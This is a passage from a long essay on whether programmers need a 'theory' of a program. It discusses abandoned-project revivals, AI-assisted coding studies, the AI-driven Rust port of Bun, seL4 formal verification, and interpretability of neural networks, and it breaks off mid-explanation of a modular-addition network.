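Every core developer had left in 315 of the projects, or 16%. Of these, 128 (41%) later gained at least one new core developer, and usually only one. In 41% of these surviving projects, or about fifty, all the new core developers were newcomers who had contributed no code before the old ones left. These projects matter most for Naur's claim. Across all the surviving projects, the new core developers had typically worked on about 41% of the files, so they were doing much more than making minor corrections.

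Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including many that were far less popular. Nearly 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. Part of the gap between 16% and 90% may come from how losses were counted. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if somebody else contributes at least a year later, so a project where everybody stopped at once isn't counted as a loss.

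The survival rates don't measure how often attempted revivals succeed. Nobody knows how many strangers tried to take over the 187 projects that failed to recover in the 2019 study, and some of those projects may have had no users left who cared. The newcomers who succeeded may not have worked from text alone, since a developer who has stopped writing code can still answer email. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers who had taken over a project, and 33 replied. Of the 29 who said what had helped them, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members. One called the existing maintainer's responsiveness the key factor.

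More than half of the respondents had taken over a project because they were using it, so they already had the part of the theory that concerns the world. The barriers respondents named most often were lack of time and lack of access to the main repository. Trouble understanding the code isn't on the list, unless it was counted under "lack of experience", which three people mentioned. But the survey reached only people who had succeeded in taking over a project.

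Most of these programs are small, which is a bigger weakness for a question about large systems. The median survivor had 54 files when its core developers left, and one person can read that much in a few weeks. The Point Cloud Library was one of the few large ones. It had 2,204 files when the last of its six core developers stopped in 2015, and most contributions to it came before then.

The studies also measure who wrote the files, not how well the changes fit the design. A project would count as surviving if a newcomer threw out half the code and rewrote it, which Naur recommends instead of revival, or buried the old structure under patches, as B's successors did. About fifty takeovers are strong evidence that newcomers can take charge of a program, but they don't show whether the newcomers recovered its theory, built another, or managed without one.

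### What people learn from code they did not write

A programmer who inherits an old program can usually assume that someone once had a theory of it, or at least of each part. That assumption is less safe when an AI system wrote the code, because the person who asked for it may never have worked out why the code is written the way it is.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learn in this situation. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several activities at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, but the gap given in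 the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the group without it had met more errors in their own code and had to fix them.

The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant:

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
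|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find errors or check the code, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

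The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. Still, other trials had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant *raised* scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, using an assistant worsened later performance without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

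Students can forget even code they have just submitted. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not, and asked each to recall a line of code from their own submission. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, against 48% of those with it. At a later quiz, 41% of the students with AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line isn't the same as having a theory, but it is hard to see how someone could justify each part of a program without remembering any of it.

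All of these trials were short, and none involved a large program. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the assistant was a chat model, GPT-4o, that responded only to questions. They expect a greater loss of knowledge with newer tools that write code without carefully worded questions.

A separate question is whether code written with AI help is harder for the next programmer to work with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no penalty when later developers extended such code. It also cites a study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues that found weaker understanding and a weaker sense of ownership among developers who use AI. Naur could accept both results, because the later developers would have lacked the theory whoever had written the code, while the developers who used AI would otherwise have built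 it themselves.

### Fewer human reviewers

In most companies, a second programmer is supposed to review a change before it goes into the program. This review catches errors, and it is also one of the few regular occasions when one programmer's theory reaches another. A study by He and colleagues examined how review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

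The number of pull requests had by then more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed about 84%, up from 19%. Human review declined because there was too much AI-written code, not because reviewers singled it out for neglect. It attracted slightly more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month.

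The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this doesn't show whether anyone still has the theory of the code, because a program that is dead in Naur's sense can keep running. The damage would show later, when the company needs a change that doesn't fit the existing code. Developers who adopted AI tools produced about 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the increase was about 12% and not statistically significant. This result fits Naur's view better, since unwritten reasons accumulate in old code. However, the newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

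### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone, in about a year, in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year. He works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, so he has an interest in the result.

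Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had it write up the discussion as a guide. Claude then traced how long each piece of data must stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table, which Sumner read over. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, after which nothing compiled, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about another twelve hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting Bun's existing tests to pass. The Rust version is now in wide use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 563 of its file names inside his installed copy of Claude Code,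 Anthropic's programming tool.

Although the port looks like half a million lines that nobody wrote or has read, Sumner kept the Rust code as close to the Zig as he could so that his team could still maintain it. The team already knew what each part of Bun was for and why it was there, and most of that knowledge should apply to the translation. The port therefore fits Naur's view rather well. Sumner replaced the entire text, and the program stayed alive because the people who had its theory stayed in charge. The port did not test what would have happened if he had handed the Zig code to strangers.

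The new knowledge in the Rust version concerns memory, and Claude made many of the decisions about it. Sumner describes an error caught by a copy of Claude that was reviewing the code. The translated code asked a library to close a data channel and then immediately released the channel's memory. Because the library finishes closing a channel slightly later, it would have used memory that was no longer reserved and then released it a second time. The reviewing copy had only the changed lines and whatever it had learned about the library in training. It explained why the line was wrong and gave a correct fix.

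### Who has the theory of AI-written code?

One answer is that nobody holds the theory. If a developer accepts code without working it out and the reviewer approves it without comment, no person can explain why it is as it is. By Naur's definition, such a program is never alive. Weizenbaum's patchworks started in a better position, because their programmers could have explained their own repairs for as long as they stayed.

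The other answer is that the model can rebuild the theory whenever someone asks. It can read the whole program in far less time than a person, and it remains available after the programmers leave. Naur thought only a human being could do this, because nobody can state rules for the similarities on which a theory depends, and he gave faces as an example. But trained networks now recognise faces without anyone having written rules for them, so his argument against rules doesn't exclude a trained model. If a model can relate a program to the world, justify its parts and respond well to requests for changes, it meets his criteria for having the theory.

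Whether any model can do this for a large program is an empirical question. Sumner's example of the data channel is encouraging, but it is small and he chose it himself. It also depended on a general fact about a well-known library, whereas the reason for the six seats is a fact about one airline's Friday timetable. If the code contains the number 6 but not the reason for it, a model might produce the plausible but wrong explanation that the airline keeps the seats free for late bookings. Moor's point also applies, because a model prompted twice might group the same instructions differently and produce two theories.

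A good test would repeat the compiler case with a model as group B. Researchers would give it the code and documents of a program whose makers are still available, ask it to propose changes, and have the makers judge whether each one fits the design. Sumner's account contains no such test, and the trials measured what people understood, not what a model could reconstruct.

Somebody would also have to judge the model's explanations, and people who have kept asking for them are best able to do so. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two participants who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result scored highest. Two people are too few to prove much, but their scores suggest that a model can pass a theory to a person in writing. This only works for reasons the model can find, so a team that plans to rely on it has more cause than before to write down its reasons, such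 as why it holds six seats.

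## Can a system be understood or trusted without a theory?

Programmers who have no theory of a program can still read its code, try to prove that the program does what it should, or rely on it because it has worked so far. If any of these lets them understand a large program without a theory, the claim that such understanding requires a theory is false.

### Reading the code

Xin Xia and colleagues (2018) recorded 3,148 hours of work by 78 professional developers and estimated that the developers spent about 58% of that time understanding programs.

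Psychologists have disagreed about how readers start to understand a program. Ruven Brooks (not the Brooks who managed OS/360) proposed in 1983 that they form a rough theory of what the whole program does before they open the file. They then divide it into smaller guesses and search the code for "beacons", telltale lines that confirm or refute each guess. For example, a reader who thinks a payroll program sorts its employees by name would look for a loop that swaps two entries.

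Nancy Pennington's 1987 experiments suggested that readers often work in the other direction. She gave 80 professional programmers short programs to study, then tested what they had understood and which lines they recognised. They grasped the order in which the program did things before they grasped what those things were for. In a second study, 40 professionals read and modified a longer program. They again understood the order of the steps first, but modifying the program helped them understand its purposes. The programmers who understood most had moved back and forth between the code and the real-world things it dealt with.

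People can start reading a program without a theory, but a study by David Littman and colleagues (1986) suggests that they need something like one to change the code correctly. Ten experienced programmers had to add a feature to a personnel database of about 250 lines. Half of them traced how data and control moved through the whole program, and their changes worked. The others read only the parts they thought they needed, missed how these interacted with the rest, and failed. The sample is tiny, and the programmers chose their own strategies, so the better ones may have preferred tracing. But the successful group learned how changing one part would affect another, which is much of what an explanatory theory provides.

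Janet Siegmund and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 11 people as they read short pieces of code. Areas involved in comprehension were less active when the code contained beacons, as one would expect if readers who recognise what the code is for have less to work out line by line. However, brain scans can't show whether the readers understood the code correctly, and nobody has tried this on a program of a million lines.

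Reading therefore seems to be a way of building a theory rather than replacing one. The exception is when the reader has a narrow question. A programmer can trace one wrong ticket price to one wrong line and fix it without understanding the booking system as a whole. Her repair is then correct as far as she has read, like those of the two men who patched the pension program.

### Proving that a kernel works

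Formal verification replaces the reader's judgement with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof usually relies on invariants. Suppose a program divides 17 by 5 by repeated subtraction. It starts with a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 17. As long as the remainder is at least 5, it takes 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient, so it stops with a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Throughout,

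17 = 5 × quotient + remainder,

and the remainder is never negative. This statement is an invariant, because it is true at the start and each pass keeps it true by moving one 5 from the remainder to the quotient. When the loop stops, the remainder is also less than 5, and these facts together are the specification of division with a remainder.

In the general method Rosenberg describes, programmers attach such statements to key points in the program, so that no loop can run without passing one, and prove that each statement leads to the next. This shows that the answer is right *if* the program stops. If the divisor is 0, the invariant holds on every pass but the loop runs forever, so programmers must prove separately that the program stops. The idea is almost as old as computers. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each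 used it to prove a small program correct, long before Robert Floyd published it in general form in 1967.

The best-known large example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Its designers reduced the kernel to a minimum and left file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

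The original seL4 proof covered 8,500 lines of C code. It was 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools. People wrote most of it by hand, and a program checked every step against the rules of logic. According to the seL4 Foundation, the team eliminated the last "sorry", the marker for a theorem assumed but not yet proved, on 29 July 2009. An earlier survey, *Program Verification*, had given just over 4,200 lines as the record for a mechanically verified program.

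The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. What they cover varies with the processor, but in outline the position in 2026 is:

| Question about seL4 | Status |
|---|---|
| Does the C code do what the specification requires? | Proved |
| Does the machine code match the C code? | Proved, so nobody has to trust the compiler |
| Does the specification keep programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission? | Proved |
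| Are the start-up code, a little low-level code and the hardware correct? | Assumed |
| Does it all hold when several processor cores run the kernel? | Proof in progress |
| Does it hold for the version that rations processor time between critical and other tasks? | Proof expected in 2027 |
| Can a program learn secrets by timing another? | Not covered, research in progress |

In March 2026, Heiser was still expecting one of seL4's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors to be completed. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has finished this proof, which shows that programs can't learn each other's information without authorisation.

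Someone who wants to know what the kernel will do can now read the specification instead of the code. The specification is therefore what Rosenberg called a theory of behaviour, and the proof is a much better reason to believe it than the tests she recommended.

seL4 also partly answers the critics who asked Dijkstra for an example of his method on a large program. But Heiser says that the effort of verification grows with the *square* of the size of the specification, which is the law Dijkstra had rejected for the effort of understanding. If a mainstream system is a thousand times as large and its specification grows in proportion, the 11 person-years become 11 million. Dividing a specification into ten equal modules would cut the work to a tenth in theory, though Heiser calls this highly optimistic because the separate specifications would add up to more than the original. The kernel itself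 has few internal divisions to exploit, since its functions depend heavily on one another.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), thirty years before the seL4 proof, that verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have heard the proof, retold it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because a chain of logic leads to it. Verifications, they said, are long and dull, so nobody will read them, and a proof that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. Some practitioners were relieved. Pomerantz, a computing manager in Philadelphia, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he shouldn't look for proofs that his programs were correct.

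De Millo and his co-authors describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results, so at least one of the proofs was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. De Millo and his co-authors conclude that a proof alone doesn't give much confidence. One could equally conclude that expert readers are poor at checking long calculations, which would count against their argument.

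Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) argue in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that people can trust proofs nobody has read if they trust the program that checks them. Their example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years, the journal's referees believed the proof but couldn't check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014. Asperti and his co-authors also repeat W. D. Maurer's 1979 analogy with compilers. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people have come to trust the compiler. In the same way, people can scrutinize one proof checker and then rely on it to check thousands of proofs.

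De Millo and colleagues also doubted that proofs could survive in practice, because real programs change constantly and they saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a version with even one line changed. They said nobody had yet verified a working system. The seL4 team has now done so, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the proofs as evolving along with the kernel. But the objection remains strong for other kinds of software. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. Somebody would have to write them all into a specification before there was anything to prove, and rewrite it after every wage agreement.

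They were wrong that an unread proof can't justify confidence, but their argument is much better if it is about understanding. They quote the mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki, who said that nobody has understood a proof merely by verifying each step, without also seeing why its author chose these steps and not others. Kathleen Creel made the same point about tracing a computation. Having a machine check 200,000 lines of proof doesn't provide this understanding.

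### What no proof covers

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is what anyone wanted. De Millo and colleagues considered this a fundamental objection, since the original wish is informal and no formal argument can connect it to the program. Maurer replied that verifying a program takes two steps, a formal one from specification to program and an informal one from wish to specification, and that neither is useful without the other. The seL4 team accepts this, and Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

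In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures on physical machines. He concluded that complete certainty about how a program will perform is impossible even in theory. The article made verification researchers furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of protest to the journal, denied that they had ever promised an absolute guarantee.

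Fetzer was right that logic can't rule out a faulty chip. Heiser says the same of seL4, where "all bets are off" if the hardware misbehaves. The proof shows what the kernel does if the processor works as described. Any use of mathematics on a physical object is conditional in the same way. A surveyor can't prove that a field has right angles, but geometry is still useful to him once he has measured them. Fetzer's objection rules out certainty, but the proof is still a strong reason for confidence.

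A proof may also make people overconfident. De Millo and colleagues give the example of Euclid, a programming language whose designers provided no special way to handle errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. If something outside the proof goes wrong, nothing is in place to limit the damage.

Rosenberg objected that verification deals with errors in programs, while a system in her sense also includes people. She thought a proof of correctness did not justify inferring that anyone could comprehend the whole system, and she feared that a complicated verifier might become one more thing nobody understood. People who work with verified software still raise the first worry. According to the summary of Anjana Rajan's keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), a system can be unpredictable as a whole even when every component behaves exactly as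 proven.

For example, if the airline ran its booking and catering programs on seL4, it could have a proof that the catering program can read the seat count but can't change it. The proof wouldn't help anyone decide whether a held seat should count as a meal.

But isolating programs does make the wider system easier to analyse, because an engineer can rule out most of the ways in which one might affect another. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists largely of components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify such components separately, since the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. Some practical evidence comes from 2021, when the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none of them succeeded. That is encouraging, though a few days of failed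 attacks don't show that the drone's other software was correct.

### Are the specification and the invariants a theory?

Someone who understands the proofs of seL4 knows a good deal about the system, so verification may have succeeded by supplying a theory of it.

As with square roots, the specification alone doesn't explain why the code works. The invariants come closer to explaining it. In the division program, the invariant explains why the answer is right and lets a reader work out what would happen if a programmer changed the loop or the starting value. If each pass took away 5 but added 2 to the quotient, the equation would fail after one pass. If the program started with −3, the remainder would already be negative, so the proof would not apply.

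The designers of seL4 had explanations of this kind for much larger matters, such as why no program can use up the kernel's memory and deprive the others of it. After start-up, the kernel hands out all free memory and keeps none to allocate for itself. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new communication channel, must provide the memory from its own share. A reader can understand this in a minute and predict that the protection would fail if the kernel had a common reserve for all programs to draw on. The full proof contains much more detail, but people could hardly have written it by hand without ideas like this one.

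Other proofs contain no such ideas. Suppose a program multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 255 using shortcuts that nobody can follow. There are only 65,536 pairs, so a computer can try them all and compare each result with ordinary multiplication. If every result matches, the check is a complete proof that the program meets its specification. But it doesn't explain why the shortcuts work or show what the program would do with 256.

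Formal verification is an alternative to theory only in some cases. People who have to find the invariants themselves construct much of a theory in the process. But when a machine can complete the verification by brute force, or with invariants that nobody reads, people gain an excellent reason to rely on the program and very little understanding of it.

People who want to build on a program may also need more than a theory recovered from its proof. Although seL4's code and proofs are public, Heiser says designing a good system on top of it takes rare expertise. Most successful deployments so far have involved either its creators or companies that had hired several graduates of their university. Naur would have expected this. The specification covers what the kernel does, but a designer also needs to know which of the many permitted ways of using it will work well.

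### A record of reliability

Most people who trust software have neither read its code nor proved it correct. They trust a navigation program because it has taken them to the right address for years. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend this kind of trust for computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's view that nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, but argue that its users can still be justified in believing the results. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

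Durán and Formanek adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today means tomorrow's is likely to be good too; otherwise, today's was just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek expect people to have reasons for thinking that their tests of reliability are themselves reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

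They list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematical model and its results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that many differently built models share
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Of these grounds for trust, only the history requires no theory. Experts have theories, and researchers can't check a program against its mathematical model without having the model. Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation above expert knowledge because those methods depend on mathematics, so one of their strongest grounds for trust relies partly on theory.

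*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the same approach to medical artificial intelligence and argues that doctors can have good reason to trust a reliable system even if they cannot see how it works.

A record of use without failures can justify a good deal of confidence in a program, even if we know nothing about how it works. If a program has a fixed chance *p* of failing on each use, the chance that it works every time in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses.

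However, trusting a system because of its history assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Durán and Formanek include this condition when they say that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a *similar* one. A history doesn't show which differences matter. Minsky's square-root program would pass a test on every whole number from one to a million, with each answer within 0.0005 of the true root. Someone might then reasonably trust it with 0.00000001, where its answer is useless. The theory of the method shows that the number must be large compared with the fixed tolerance, which the million successful tests would not have revealed.

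Engineers made this mistake with the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. They reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The programmers left this conversion unprotected because they had worked out that the number could not get that large on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit. The main and backup units ran the same software, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. The routine was still running at that point, although Ariane 5 needed it only before lift-off.

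The software's record of success was genuine, and it would probably have worked again on another Ariane 4, but the engineers did not know why it had worked. The inquiry board found no reference to the reason in the source code and said that the volume of documentation had obscured it.

A formal proof might not have helped the engineers either if it had assumed the flight path of Ariane 4. It would have been valid but would not have applied to the new rocket. Unlike a history of successful flights, though, a proof must include an explicit list of its assumptions, which an engineer could have compared with the new flight path before the launch.

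A defender of reliabilism can reply that nobody had established the software's reliability for Ariane 5, so the engineers weren't justified in trusting it. That is correct, and Durán and Formanek want researchers to check whether a model suits its intended use. Doing so requires either tests under the new conditions or some account of what the program's success depends on. Scientists took the first approach when they ran CESM2 on the last ice age. Before a rocket's first flight, engineers can simulate the new conditions, but only those they think to include.

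### Trust before understanding

Trusting a program therefore doesn't require a theory of how it works. An exhaustive check or a long record under stable conditions can give a person excellent reasons to rely on it. The claim that understanding requires a theory is much more plausible. Reading and hand-written proofs helped people understand their programs by leading them to general statements about why the parts behave as they do, while the exhaustive check and the record gave them no understanding.

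This result is partly a matter of definition, because anyone who found another way to reach such general statements would count as having found an explanatory theory. But a theory can be more modest than calculus. The account of how seL4 allocates memory qualifies, although it applies to only one kernel and its designers invented it. Weizenbaum's examples suggest that he expected a program's theory to come from an established science, but he didn't need to require that.

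De Millo and colleagues mention Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a method that engineers trusted for years before anyone could explain it. The original Cuthill-McKee algorithm orders the unknowns in a large set of equations to make the equations easier to solve. Programmers discovered that reversing this order worked much better, and they used the reversed version in real work well before mathematicians proved that it was superior.

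An example with four unknowns shows the kind of reason they had been missing. Suppose A shares an equation with each of B, C and D, but B, C and D share none with one another. Solving for an unknown and substituting the result links all the remaining unknowns it shared equations with, and each new link adds arithmetic. The original method might eliminate the unknowns in the order B, A, C, D, in which case removing A links C to D. In the reverse order, D and C go first, and each is linked only to A, so no new links appear.

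Engineers were right to use the reversed order even when they knew only its track record. Knowing why it works also lets them predict when it won't help. For example, if the four unknowns form a chain, with A linked only to B, B to C and C to D, reversing the order doesn't help because working from either end creates no new links.

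## Can a trained neural network have an explanatory theory?

The programmers of even a patchwork program could once have explained the parts they wrote. But no person chose the parameters of a trained neural network, and nobody had a reason for giving a parameter the value 0.37 instead of 0.41. So there is no programmers' theory of the network to recover from documents or retired staff.

In other respects, researchers know far more about a network than about most old software. They can read the training code, keep all the examples and repeat the training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they can also measure and manipulate everything inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Neuroscientists had already seen that such access might not be enough for understanding. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale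 Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand a network if we already knew its connections, training rule and whole training history.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous, and a doctor asks why it classified a particular mole as cancerous. Three kinds of theory might help her. A theory of the training would explain how adjusting parameters on labelled photographs produces a network that sorts new ones well. A theory of the mechanism would explain what the trained network calculates from this photograph. A theory of the domain would explain how melanomas differ from harmless moles.

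### The code that trains the network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that researchers should aim for the theory of the training, at least for now. Programmers can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on an introductory course come to understand those lines. But Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to millions of parameters.

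One view is that people can only understand what they can describe compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. When this view was put forward, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

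Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world itself. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but no principle would let anyone deduce these facts. Brooks said much the same about payroll rules, but those rules depended on each other only where one referred to another. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it stores what it has learned about balloons separately from what it has learned about clowns.

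The training code is more useful than the parameters to someone who wants to build another network. But it doesn't answer the doctor's question, because the same code could have trained a network on pictures of cats.

People who understand the code probably do not have a full theory of the training either. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered an effect now called grokking because he forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, and then it suddenly began to answer new questions correctly. Anyone could have read the training code without expecting this, much as anyone can read the Collatz loop without knowing whether it always stops.

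### Learning about the world from an opaque network

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, concerns the theory of the domain. Sullivan argues that people can use a network to understand the domain even if they can't see how the network works, provided they have evidence that what it has learned matches what happens in the world. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

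Her simplest example is a checkerboard model, not a neural network. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This shows that mild preferences *could* segregate a city, and nobody needed to know whether Schelling had used a computer or a real board to understand why. It took later research on people's actual preferences to provide some evidence that they do.

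Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies melanomas in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Another, trained on the records of over 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. Its developers' explanation suggests that it partly follows doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the causes of disease.
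- The last one guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five photographs each of two men, one gay and one straight, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and on conventions for dating-profile pictures.

Sullivan concludes that opacity isn't the obstacle to understanding, because the cases are equally opaque but differ in how well people understand them. But people had to know something about what the networks responded to before they could draw these distinctions. Sullivan accepts this, and mentions saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the result. Such a map can show that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Her argument therefore shows that people still need a theory of the mechanism, though a rough one is enough.

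The comparison with Schelling is also less close than it looks, because his model leaves hidden only how somebody programmed the rule, while in the network for patients the rule itself is hidden. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan says that machine learning starts from data rather than from a theory or hypothesis. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, says that others often repeat Sullivan's view, but treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without necessarily giving its causes.

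Even if Sullivan is right, a doctor who learns about moles in this way understands moles better, but not the program. To understand the program, she would need a theory of how it works.

### Neuroscience on a known chip

One way to look for a mechanism in a network is to record its activity and damage its parts, as neuroscientists do with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and is virtually identical to the processor in an early Atari games console. A simulation reproduced its 3,510 transistors well enough to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

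For the damage experiments, they forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games failed with 1,560 of the transistors, two failed with 200, and only one failed with 186. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits. If only Donkey Kong needs a certain carry before its first picture, damaging the transistor for that carry will stop only that game, and a careless researcher might conclude that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

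The other methods had similar results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong matches for a few transistors | The matching transistors shown in the study don't control brightness directly |
| Look for rhythms in regions of the chip | Patterns much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
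| Test whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another | Some correct connections, such as from the registers to the accumulator | In Pitfall it missed the connection back from the accumulator to the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out instructions |

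None of the methods led to the hierarchical account that engineering students learn. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that contains adders. The adders are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own study. A brain differs from a chip in many ways, and their methods were standard, not the newest. The games also made poor experiments because they exercise many functions at once. Damaging a transistor would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They add that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect any. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a processor, but not with the approaches they were using. Another problem is that the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program the chip reads, so even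 a perfect theory of the chip wouldn't explain why a barrel rolls.

Biologists have since made the same comparison. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, suggests that the study of gene regulation may be in a similar situation, with a lot of data but often no satisfying mechanism.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied an easier subject, a network that did only one task and that they could run on every possible input. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returned the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock add in the same way, but with 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind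 today's language models. It gave every possible answer a score and picked the one with the highest score.

The researchers concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It then scores each possible answer c by

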